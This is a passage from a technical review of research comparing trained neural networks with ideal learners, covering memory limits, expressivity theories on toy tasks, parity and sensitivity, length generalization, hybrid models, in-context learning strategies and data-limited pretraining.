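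Without a buffer, fading made the networks slightly worse. Their loss rose by 0.007 at one setting, and they made many spelling mistakes, apparently because the fading affected even the pieces of a single word. Thamma and Heilbron then added the buffer, on the grounds that people also retain the last few words almost perfectly for a moment. With a buffer, fading improved the networks:

| Change from perfect memory | 10 million words | 100 million words |
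|---|---|---|
| Loss, 10-token buffer | −0.0135 | −0.0207 |
| BLiMP score, percentage points | +1.0 | +2.3 |

A 5-token buffer reduced the loss by 0.006 in the smaller collection. These effects are small. A fall of 0.0135 in loss means the network gives each correct token about 1.4% more probability on average, and the loss varied about as much between random starting points. Matching the pairs made the effect detectable. The effect was also consistent across several settings, as long as there was a buffer and the fading was steep enough.

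The gains in grammar came mostly from rules such as subject-verb agreement, where the relevant words are usually close together. Performance didn't get significantly worse on any type of rule. Knowledge of irregular forms such as *broken* didn't change, which makes sense because it depends on single words.

The simplest explanation is that fading memory gives the network a useful bias toward nearby words, which most words depend on. A transformer with perfect memory has to learn this from the data. Thamma and Heilbron also consider the possibility that a learner who loses the exact words must store something more abstract, but their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. They expect the benefit to shrink for networks that read billions of words. In their experiments, it grew from one point on BLiMP with the smaller collection of text to more than two with the larger one,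 although the networks also went through the smaller collection about 200 times and the larger one only about 20 times.

That much repetition limits the comparison with children. The networks forgot words within a passage but were trained on the same passage many times, whereas a child who misses a sentence usually doesn't hear it again.

Fading also made the networks worse at predicting people's reading times. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a network's probabilities can help to predict how long they take. Thamma and Heilbron measured how much these probabilities improved a statistical prediction based on word length and frequency. In data from 181 people who pressed a button to see each word, fading reduced the improvement in log-likelihood by 176 for networks trained on 10 million words and by 98 for those trained on 100 million. In eye-tracking data from ten people, the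 reductions were 17 and 18. These figures are totals over all the reading times in each dataset, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect.

Very large language models also predict reading times worse than smaller ones do. One explanation is that they are trained on far more text than any person reads, but that can't apply to networks trained on 10 million words. Another is that they have memorized rare words and so predict reading times for them that are too short. Fading did worsen predictions mostly on rare words, but not by making the predicted times too short. Thamma and Heilbron leave the cause open. Two other groups had found that favoring recent words improves the prediction of reading times, but one added this preference only after training and adjusted it to fit the reading times, and the other used a version that reaches much further back than human short-term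 memory.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) returned to Elman's idea of a memory that grows. They severely limited a transformer's memory at first, then relaxed the limit during training until the network had perfect memory. This network did better on grammar tests than networks with no limit or a constant one. According to Thamma and Heilbron, most of the improvement appeared late in training, when little of the limit remained. That could mean the early restriction had prepared the network to use a full memory well, as Elman thought. Mita and colleagues did not measure loss or reading times, and Thamma and Heilbron did not test a changing limit. It is therefore unclear whether a growing memory would avoid the damage to reading-time predictions.

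## Transformers trained on tasks whose difficulty theory predicts

Nobody can work out in advance which rules of English a network should be able to learn from 100 million words. For simpler tasks, such as adding two binary numbers or checking that brackets match, there are theorems about what transformers can do, and researchers can compare these with how trained transformers perform.

Most of the theorems concern expressivity. A typical one shows that some setting of a transformer's parameters solves a task for inputs of every length, or that no setting does. This is a kind of result about an ideal learner, one that could try every setting and keep the best. Such a learner would find a good setting if one existed, but gradient descent may not. The positive prediction therefore becomes that transformers will learn a task easily when a good setting exists, and the negative prediction that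 they will fail when none does.

### Seven theories

The seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared simplify transformers in different ways, most importantly in how they treat attention. In hard attention, each calculation picks out a single position, while in soft attention it takes a weighted average over many. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that practical models use soft attention.

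- The star-free theory assumes hard attention that only looks backward. Such a transformer can follow the order of events but can't tell whether a count is odd or even.
- The AC⁰ theory assumes hard attention in both directions. It compares transformers with circuits that have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates.
- The TC⁰ theory allows soft attention and adds threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. These circuits can do anything such a transformer can, and probably more.
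- C-RASP is a programming language in which the only way to combine information from different positions is to count how many positions so far meet some condition. Any C-RASP program can be converted into a transformer.
- The MPC theory (for "massively parallel computation") treats the positions as computers with small memories that exchange messages in rounds.
- The BAPO theory ("bounded attention prefix oracles") asks how much information has to pass from the first part of an input to the rest.
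- The sensitivity theory asks how many bits of the input would change the answer if they were flipped. It is the only one of the seven about training.

### Nineteen tasks and three tests

Altabaa and colleagues worked out what each theory predicts for 19 tasks, proving new theorems where necessary, and then ran three tests.

In the first experiment, they trained each small, four-layer transformer on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. The training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples. In the second, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding (how a transformer represents the order of its input). In the third, they gave five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the tasks at sizes up to 128, with reasoning turned off. The newest of the five dates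 from March 2026.

A task counted as solved if any single network or model reached 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing usually scores 0. These are the results, with the number of theories that had predicted each task to be easy:

| Task | Predicted easy | Same size | Larger sizes | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? Is any bit 1? | 7 of 7 | yes | yes | yes |
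| Majority: are at least half the bits 1? | 4 of 7 | yes | yes | no |
| Parity of all the bits | 3 of 7 | no | no | no |
| Look up the symbol at a given position | 5 of 7 | yes | – | no |
| Look up two or three bits and combine them (two tasks) | 5 of 7 | no | – | no |
| Combine two or three bits at fixed hidden positions (two tasks) | 7 of 7 | yes | yes | – |
| Binary addition | 4 of 7 | no | no | no |
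| Matching brackets, limited depth (two tasks) | 6 of 6 | yes | no | no |
| Matching brackets, any depth, one type | 3 of 6 | no | yes | no |
| Matching brackets, any depth, two types | 2 of 6 | no | no | no |
| Find the last earlier use of a symbol and report what followed it | 5 of 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Do that two or three times in a row (two tasks) | 5 of 6 | no | no | no |
| Is a given link in a list of links? | 4 of 6 | no | no | yes |
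| Does a path connect two points? (two tasks) | 0 of 6 | no | no | no |

No theory got everything right. Counting the "hard" and "easy" predictions separately for the first test shows a clear difference between them:

| Theory | "Hard" right, same size | "Easy" right, same size | All right, larger sizes | All right, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
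| AC⁰ | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Total | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | | |

Overall, 85% of the "hard" predictions were right, compared with 57% of the "easy" ones. Part of this gap is due to the choice of tasks. The networks failed on 11 of the 19, so a "hard" prediction made at random would be right 58% of the time and an "easy" one 42%. The two path-finding tasks, which six theories predicted to be hard and none to be easy, account for 12 of the 34 correct "hard" predictions. Without those tasks, 22 of 28 "hard" predictions were right, or 79%.

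TC⁰ and MPC made identical predictions, and when they predicted that a task would be easy, that was little evidence that it was. Each predicted 10 tasks correctly, while calling every task hard would have been correct for 11. In the test of language models, calling everything hard would have been correct 15 times out of 17, which is better than any of the theories did.

### Where the predictions went wrong

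All six wrong "hard" predictions came from theories that leave out an ability real transformers have. Three theories wrongly predicted that majority would be hard because they assume hard attention, which can't average over the whole input. With soft attention, a transformer can average the bits and check whether the result is at least one half. The star-free theory and C-RASP wrongly predicted that looking up a symbol would be hard, and C-RASP made the same mistake about finding what followed a symbol the last time it appeared.

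C-RASP lacks attention that depends on a query, which can make its programs much larger. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a lookup among 2^m items, a single soft attention calculation needs a width proportional to m, while the size of a C-RASP program must grow at least as fast as 2^m/m.

These errors don't refute the negative prediction, because the theories describe a weaker learner than the one that succeeded. A theorem about every length also can't rule out success at length 256, where a large enough network could in principle memorize all the answers.

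The predictions that wrongly called a task easy have several causes. A proof that a transformer can do a task often relies on hand-designed parameters. For example, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that an earlier transformer for parity needed a positional encoding that depends on input length, which transformers don't usually have. Other tasks were predicted to be easy only because nobody had ruled them out.

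Some of these failures might also disappear with better training. Altabaa and colleagues used one learning rate and 2,048 training steps throughout the first test. Accuracy on binary addition was still improving with more data, and other researchers have successfully trained networks to add by changing how the networks represent positions.

The form of the training data can matter a great deal when a transformer learns to check whether a link is in a list. The small networks failed when the only feedback was on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and added feedback on whether each link was the one in question. With these changes, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best one reached 87%. Because the input order and the feedback changed together, it isn't clear which mattered more, but a small transformer can evidently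 represent the solution.

### Why parity is hard to train

The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP theories correctly predicted that transformers would fail on parity, but probably for the wrong reason. They predict failure on long inputs, whereas the networks failed on strings of 8 bits. Only 256 such strings exist, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. A learner could memorize the answers, but the five networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained on this much data got between 49.7% and 59.1% of their training examples right.

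The obstacle is therefore optimization. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings, according to Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

Hahn and Rofin attribute the transformers' difficulty with parity to how sensitive it is to its input. A task's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all input strings. For majority with three bits, the string 110 has sensitivity 2, because flipping either 1 changes the answer but flipping the 0 does not. The string 111 has sensitivity 0, and the average over all eight strings is 1.5. For parity with three bits, the average is 3, because flipping any bit changes the answer. With 101 bits, the averages are about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

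Attention makes high sensitivity difficult. It averages over n positions, so changing one bit typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. For that shift to flip the answer, the network has to amplify it, either with large parameters or with layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. But when the amplification is strong, a tiny change in the parameters alters it greatly, and the network loses its sensitivity.

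Their theorem measures this by moving all the parameters a small distance in a random direction. Suppose the two possible answers are +1 and −1. For a wide network and long inputs, the average squared change in its output is then at least roughly

average sensitivity ÷ n

however small the movement. For parity this is 1, the same as the squared error of a network that always outputs 0 and so knows nothing about the answer. For majority it shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. The settings that solve parity are therefore isolated points with much worse settings all around them. Hahn and Rofin call them sharp minima, and they are hard for gradient descent to find.

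Experiments on transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits agree with this. For parity, the sharpness of the solutions rose steadily with input length. For majority and two other tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

The theory also predicts an inductive bias toward less sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible inputs to a random function of 10 bits, then had them predict the outputs for the rest. The transformers learned a less sensitive function than the real one, and the bias was stronger when they had seen fewer examples.

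This account doesn't fully explain the failure at 8 bits, because the theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and describes which solutions exist, not how training proceeds. Hahn and Rofin also report 39 successful training runs on 25 bits, so transformers can sometimes fit parity on much longer strings than the ones Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed on. Hahn and Rofin discarded unsuccessful runs, so their count doesn't show how often training succeeds. Their networks could also attend in both directions, and they varied the training settings. One of these differences may explain why they succeeded on longer strings.

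Removing the usual traps for gradient descent might not be enough either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies parity in a different kind of network, which has none of these traps. Even when the network has half learned parity, some path leads downhill to the solution. But the loss is almost flat at the start of every such path, and flatter still for longer strings.

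### Allowing intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy if a transformer can write down intermediate results. At each step it can output the parity of the bits so far, which depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step then stays below a fixed limit. When they trained transformers this way, the solutions were not sharp even for strings of about 300 bits.

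The expressivity theories also cover only a single pass through the network. With enough intermediate steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, so a prediction that a task is hard no longer applies. When Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions with a medium amount of reasoning, it solved most versions of the tasks at every size up to 128, including path finding, which is hard according to every expressivity theory. The exceptions were matching brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. The bracket tasks required a long list of every symbol that could legally come next at each point, and Altabaa and colleagues think this format caused the failures.

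Some theory explains why steps help training as well as expressivity. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that a two-layer transformer trained with an idealized form of gradient descent can learn to search for a path one step at a time, and can then do so on graphs that were not in its training data.

Without reasoning, the five language models failed on majority and on looking up a symbol. Small transformers learned both tasks from scratch, so a limit on what transformers can express doesn't explain the failures. The small transformers had thousands of examples of a single task, while the language models had three examples in a prompt and whatever they had learned from general training.

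### A learner that picks the simplest transformer

An ideal learner that relies only on an expressivity theorem has no reason to choose between two transformers that fit the same data. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an ideal learner that prefers simple transformers and asked when it would generalize to longer inputs.

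For each length n, the learner sees the right output for every input up to length n/2. It picks a transformer with nearly the lowest complexity score among those that can take inputs of length n and reproduce those outputs exactly. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the parameters. It also penalizes attention that depends on the distance between two positions, because a network might otherwise use distances that never came up in training.

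Huang and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program solves the task, then once n is large enough, the learner will be right on inputs up to length n after seeing inputs only up to length n/2. Their version of C-RASP can also use some information about position, such as whether two symbols are next to each other. The proof resembles the arguments about identification in the limit. A transformer that solves the task at every length has some fixed complexity score, and only finitely many different algorithms have that score or a lower one. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length and is ruled out, so eventually only correct ones remain.

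The theory predicts the behavior of real networks well, even though real training is very different from the learning it assumes. With n = 50 and binary strings, the theory's learner would need the answers for about 67 million inputs and then a perfect search over transformers. Huang and colleagues trained real transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic problems, such as copying a string, success matched whether a C-RASP program existed. They also tested 17 regular languages, having found programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. The transformers generalized only on the 13.

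One of the four languages consists of strings of the letters a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. It looks trivial, since a machine with two states can recognize it. Huang and colleagues report that C-RASP predicts the results much better than theories based on circuits or on the usual measures of how complex a regular language is.

C-RASP was also the best predictor of length generalization in Altabaa and colleagues' tests, where 13 of its 16 predictions were right. These tests were harder, with inputs up to eight times as long as those in training, but also more lenient, because one success in 135 runs was enough. For brackets of one type and any depth, only one of the 27 combinations worked, and from only one of its five starting points. That combination used no positional encoding and handled inputs of size 256 after training on sizes up to 32. Yet the networks in the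 first test, which had a different encoding, failed at size 256 even when they trained on it. Different tasks needed different encodings, and none of the seven theories explains which tasks need which.

The guarantee for the ideal learner doesn't say how long the training inputs have to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no program can calculate a sufficient length for every C-RASP task. For a narrower class, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, they found a sufficient length that a program can calculate, and it grows exponentially with the size of the task's description. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls similar results for training by gradient descent a major task for future work.

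The success of C-RASP is still the best evidence in this area that results about an ideal learner can predict what a bounded one acquires. It probably succeeds partly because Huang and colleagues' ideal learner has an inductive bias roughly like that of real training, whereas an expressivity theorem alone assumes no bias.

### A more expressive model at full scale

The experiments above all used toy tasks. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether greater expressivity helps a full-sized language model. They argue that designers should make a network as expressive as possible while keeping it practical to train, and trust training to find a good solution.

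A hybrid model combines attention layers with recurrent layers. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track the values of five variables through arbitrarily many swaps. A recurrent layer can, because it updates a running memory as it reads. But that memory has a fixed size, so it can't reliably look up an item in a very long list, which attention does easily. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can track a variable through many swaps and then use its value to find an item in a list, a task that neither kind of layer can do alone.

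Small trained models behaved as the theory predicted. The hybrid was essentially perfect on the combined task at every size Merrill and colleagues tried, while the other two models got worse as the task grew. The researchers also removed the recurrent layers' negative eigenvalues, which let an update swap two stored values. The hybrid's accuracy with 128 swaps fell to 57%, where guessing would score 50%. Since the rest of the design stayed the same, this is good evidence that expressivity made the difference. However, the training data included checks that revealed the variables' values along the way, so the models had more help than the final answer alone would give.

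The full-sized model, Olmo Hybrid, has 7 billion parameters, and three quarters of its layers are recurrent. Its training closely followed that of Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer of about the same size. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer.

Experiments on smaller models, with identical data and training settings, point the same way. Merrill and colleagues fitted the formula

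loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The differences in E and A were not conclusive. Taken alone, the lower B means that the hybrid can bring the last term down to a given value with a little over 40% fewer tokens.

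The role of expressivity in this improvement is less certain. Replacing attention with recurrent layers changes a network's inductive bias as well as what it can express, and the 7-billion-parameter comparison didn't include a hybrid without negative eigenvalues, which would have helped separate the two effects. The gains also didn't appear where the theory most suggests they would. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the hybrid's advantage with examples of computer code, but after the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored 17.1 on code and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After a further stage, Olmo Hybrid scored 32.9 and Olmo 3 scored 32.1. On multiple-choice questions about science and technology, Olmo Hybrid led by more than three points after both stages.

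Merrill and colleagues suggest that text contains many small tasks, and that a more expressive network can learn a larger share of them, which makes each token more useful. They show that this would lower B and leave the exponents unchanged, which matches their measurements. They present this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test. It assumes that training finds most of what a network can express, which was often false for the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained.

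## Measurements of how close trained networks come to the best use of their data

Merrill and colleagues' comparison shows that one network design learned more from each token than another, but it doesn't show how far either was from the best possible use of the text. To measure that distance, researchers need to know what an ideal learner would have predicted. They can calculate this exactly for some artificial tasks, but for ordinary text they can only estimate it by training networks with almost no limit on computation.

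### Regression problems inside a prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on small prediction problems. Each problem has eight hidden weights. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing eight inputs with an output, which is their weighted sum plus random noise. In what researchers call in-context learning, the network predicts each output from the examples before it, with its parameters fixed.

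Raventós and colleagues took the weights for each training prompt from a finite collection of weight lists, and they varied how many lists the collection contained. They compared the networks with two ideal learners that have different priors over the hidden weights. The memorizing learner's prior includes only the lists in the collection. The general learner's prior allows any numbers as weights, with probabilities given by the bell curve from which the researchers drew the collection.

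A version with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the collection contains only the weights 1 and 3, but a new problem has the weight 2.5. Every input is 1, and every output happens to be exactly 2.5. With the amount of noise that Raventós and colleagues used, the two learners estimate the weight as follows:

| Examples seen | Memorizing learner | General learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
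| 4 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

The memorizing learner does better when the weight really is 1 or 3, but no number of examples can lead it to 2.5.

With up to about 64 lists, the networks performed almost exactly like the memorizing learner, doing as well as possible on the lists from their training and badly on new ones. With more lists, they began to depart from the memorizing learner and did much better than it on new problems. With a large but still finite collection, they came close to the general learner. They then did slightly worse than they could have on the training lists, although training rewarded only performance on those lists, and they could solve new problems only because of this shortfall.

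Training on more prompts made a network more like the memorizing learner when the number of lists was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like the general learner when it was above. The threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the parameters toward zero during training.

Raventós and colleagues call the networks' behavior with many lists "non-Bayesian", but it is non-Bayesian only relative to a prior limited to the training lists. The general learner is also Bayesian, with a different prior. Theory about ideal learners therefore describes these networks well if one knows which prior to give the ideal learner.

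### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which of the two strategies a network would adopt. They used the regression task and two others: estimating the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws, and classifying items from labeled examples. In all three, the networks mostly behaved like the memorizing learner, the general learner or a mixture of the two. With an intermediate number of training tasks, a network often resembled the general learner first and the memorizing learner later.

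Their formula compares how well each strategy fits the training data with how complex it is:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the general and memorizing strategies on the training data, and K_G and K_M are their description lengths. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these lengths by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The memorizing strategy must store every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. The network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorizing strategy.

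If α were 0 and β were 1, the formula would have the same form as the one Chater's ideal learner uses to compare the description lengths of two grammars. The fitted values therefore describe how the network departs from that learner. A positive α means each step adds less evidence than the one before, and β changes how heavily complexity counts.

Suppose α is 0.5, the complexity term is 10, and the first term also reaches 10 after 10,000 steps. The two strategies then have equal weight. At 2,500 steps the first term is 5, and the memorizing strategy's weight is 0.7%. At 40,000 steps the first term is 20, and the memorizing strategy's weight is over 99.99%. If extra tasks doubled the complexity term and left the difference in loss unchanged, the strategies would not reach equal weight until 40,000 steps, four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the delay would grow faster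 than the number of tasks, and mostly found that it did.

For each setting, they fitted only α, β and γ to some of the networks' predictions, and also tested the formula on others. On average, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on regression. It matched 92% of their classifications, and its rank correlation with their predictions about urns was 0.97. The formula also correctly located the boundary between the two strategies, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

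Unlike Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues found that during very long training, networks kept drifting slowly toward memorizing even when they had trained on many tasks. Above the threshold, the switch to memorizing may therefore still happen but take longer than anyone trains. Under the formula, general behavior can last indefinitely only when there are so many tasks that the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

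This method uses ideal learners to make some of the most accurate predictions of what trained networks acquire. But it depends on knowing both candidate strategies in advance and fitting three numbers to networks that have already been trained. Nobody has a comparable list of strategies for ordinary language.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can make nearly perfect predictions without acquiring the rules that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and predicted their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

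Vafa and colleagues then tested the network's inductive bias. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A learner that has acquired this description should rely on it when learning something new from a few examples. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depend on these variables, trained the network further on a small sample of each, and checked how it extrapolated. It often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

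They also trained it further to predict the force of gravity. Its predictions were poor even for our solar system. When they searched for a formula that described its predictions across thousands of systems, they got nonsense, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's formula every time.

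That comparison may be unfair. Under Newton's law, the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass. Even an ideal learner may therefore be unable to work out the force from the positions.

This objection doesn't apply to two simpler tests, in which the sequence fully determines the situation. In one, a marker moves along a row of five positions. From the first position, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second, so a learner that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The researchers gave each position a random label, trained the networks further on a few examples, and measured whether they gave the same label to sequences that ended in the same position and whether they distinguished sequences that ended in different ones. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0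 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, although both had always chosen legal moves in their original task.

The other test used the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better overall than one with no such training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move but leaves out much of the information about the board's position.

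Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then checked how accurately a simple linear formula could read physical quantities from the networks' internal activity:

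| Positions the network could see | Variance explained, force | Variance explained, shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

When the network had a long memory, it represented the ellipse that a planet follows, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. It represented the force instead when it had only the planet's last two positions. Two positions are enough in principle, because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity.

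Here too, a memory limit changed what a learner acquired, but networks with longer memories predicted orbits more accurately. Choosing networks by prediction error alone would have favored those that represented force less well. Liu and colleagues also used an easier problem, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Their method shows that a quantity is present inside a network, but not that the network would use it to learn something new.

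### Training a prior into a network

If a network's inductive bias is the problem, one remedy is to train that bias. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to combine a Bayesian learner's ability to learn from few examples with a network's ability to handle ordinary text. They based their prior on a model like Yang and Piantadosi's, in which shorter descriptions of a language are more probable.

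The method trains an LSTM on many artificial languages. For each one, a copy of the network learns from a sample and is then tested on strings it has not seen. The copy's errors on the test are used to adjust the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy will learn faster. After 25,000 rounds, the network starts from parameters that suit languages with short descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths report that it could then learn formal patterns from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model does. It also learned some English grammar from a collection of text, and did better than a standard network on recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases.

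In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that the method gives the network a good starting point rather than a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns. Once this network starts on a new language, it is trained only to reduce its errors on the examples. McCoy and Griffiths stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, the network's loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

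They also question the measure of success, which compares the 25 most common strings. In one of the languages, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After 1,000 examples, the network got a perfect score on this measure, but it could tell where a string should end only up to 38 *a*'s. After 100,000 examples, that limit had risen only to 45. An LSTM can represent the correct rule, so the network's design did not prevent it from doing better.

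This failure has little effect on prediction, because only about one string in five million in this language has more than 38 *a*'s, so the network almost never meets a string that it would end in the wrong place. It was still not ideal on ordinary strings, since its loss after 1,000 examples was 0.306 per symbol and the lowest possible loss is 0.273. The network learned to predict the language fairly well without acquiring the rule, whereas Yang and Piantadosi's learner found a program that works for strings of any length.

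### Removing the compute limit on real text

Nobody knows the lowest loss a learner could reach on ordinary English after reading a given amount of it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated this limit by holding the amount of text fixed and increasing computation. They used 200 million tokens from the web, a little more text than BabyLM's larger track allows, and measured the loss on unseen web text.

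The baseline was the usual approach of repeating the text and making the network larger. Both helped at first and then led to overfitting, in which a network fits accidental features of its training text and gets worse on new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss from this approach was about 3.75.

The main remedy was weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual for the largest networks. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger networks were always better. The results closely followed the curve

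loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term disappears and leaves a projected limit of 3.43.

They then trained several networks of 300 million parameters each, separately on the same text, and averaged their predictions (an ensemble). The projected limit for infinitely many of these networks was 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single network of infinite size. Three networks were enough to get below 3.43. Letting each network overfit somewhat more, with more passes over the text and less weight decay, lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. When both the number of networks and their size grew without bound, the projected limit was 3.17.

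Kim and colleagues cite a theory that each network learns only some of the useful features in the data, and that different networks learn different ones. Ensembles also come a little closer to Bayesian learning than a single network does, because they average over several parameter settings.

The baseline would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. This estimate depends on several fitted curves, one extrapolated from another. A more conservative estimate uses the best ensemble actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. The baseline would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. By either estimate, standard training left most of the available information unused.

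The saving doesn't require a huge final model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of that size. The generated text contained no information from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the improvement must have come from extracting more information from those tokens.

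Lower loss also brought better test results. The best ensemble scored about 9% higher than the best baseline network on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing language model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The single model used settings from earlier work that they had not tuned, so part of the difference comes from the ensemble's better settings.

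### Why the limits belong to training recipes

The four limits (3.43, 3.34, 3.27 and 3.17) all come from the same 200 million tokens. Each estimates the loss that one training recipe would reach with unlimited computation. The lowest possible loss cannot be 3.43, since other recipes went below it, and nothing in the method suggests that it is 3.17.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found further improvements by varying choices that earlier studies had mostly left fixed, using a network with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens. One of these choices was the batch size, the number of sequences the network processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Cutting it from 512 to 64 reduced the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes through the data from 8 to 20. Min suggests that small batches make training noisier, which helps prevent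 overfitting.

Kim and colleagues had also used a small batch, but they kept the sequences in the same order on every pass. In Min's experiments, keeping the order fixed gave a loss of 3.011, and changing it gave 2.977. Regrouping the documents into new sequences on each pass, together with two changes to how the network represents tokens, reduced the loss to 2.946. With these changes, the best number of passes was 32.

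Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, improved on strong weight decay by hiding random tokens in a second copy of each sequence and training the network to predict the next token in both copies. With 100 million tokens of text, this lowered the loss of a network with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

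A projected limit therefore gives only an upper bound on the best possible learner's loss. If the extrapolation is right, that learner can reach a loss of 3.17 or lower on these 200 million tokens, and the standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text, or more, to match it. Estimates of epiplexity also depend on the choice of network and training.

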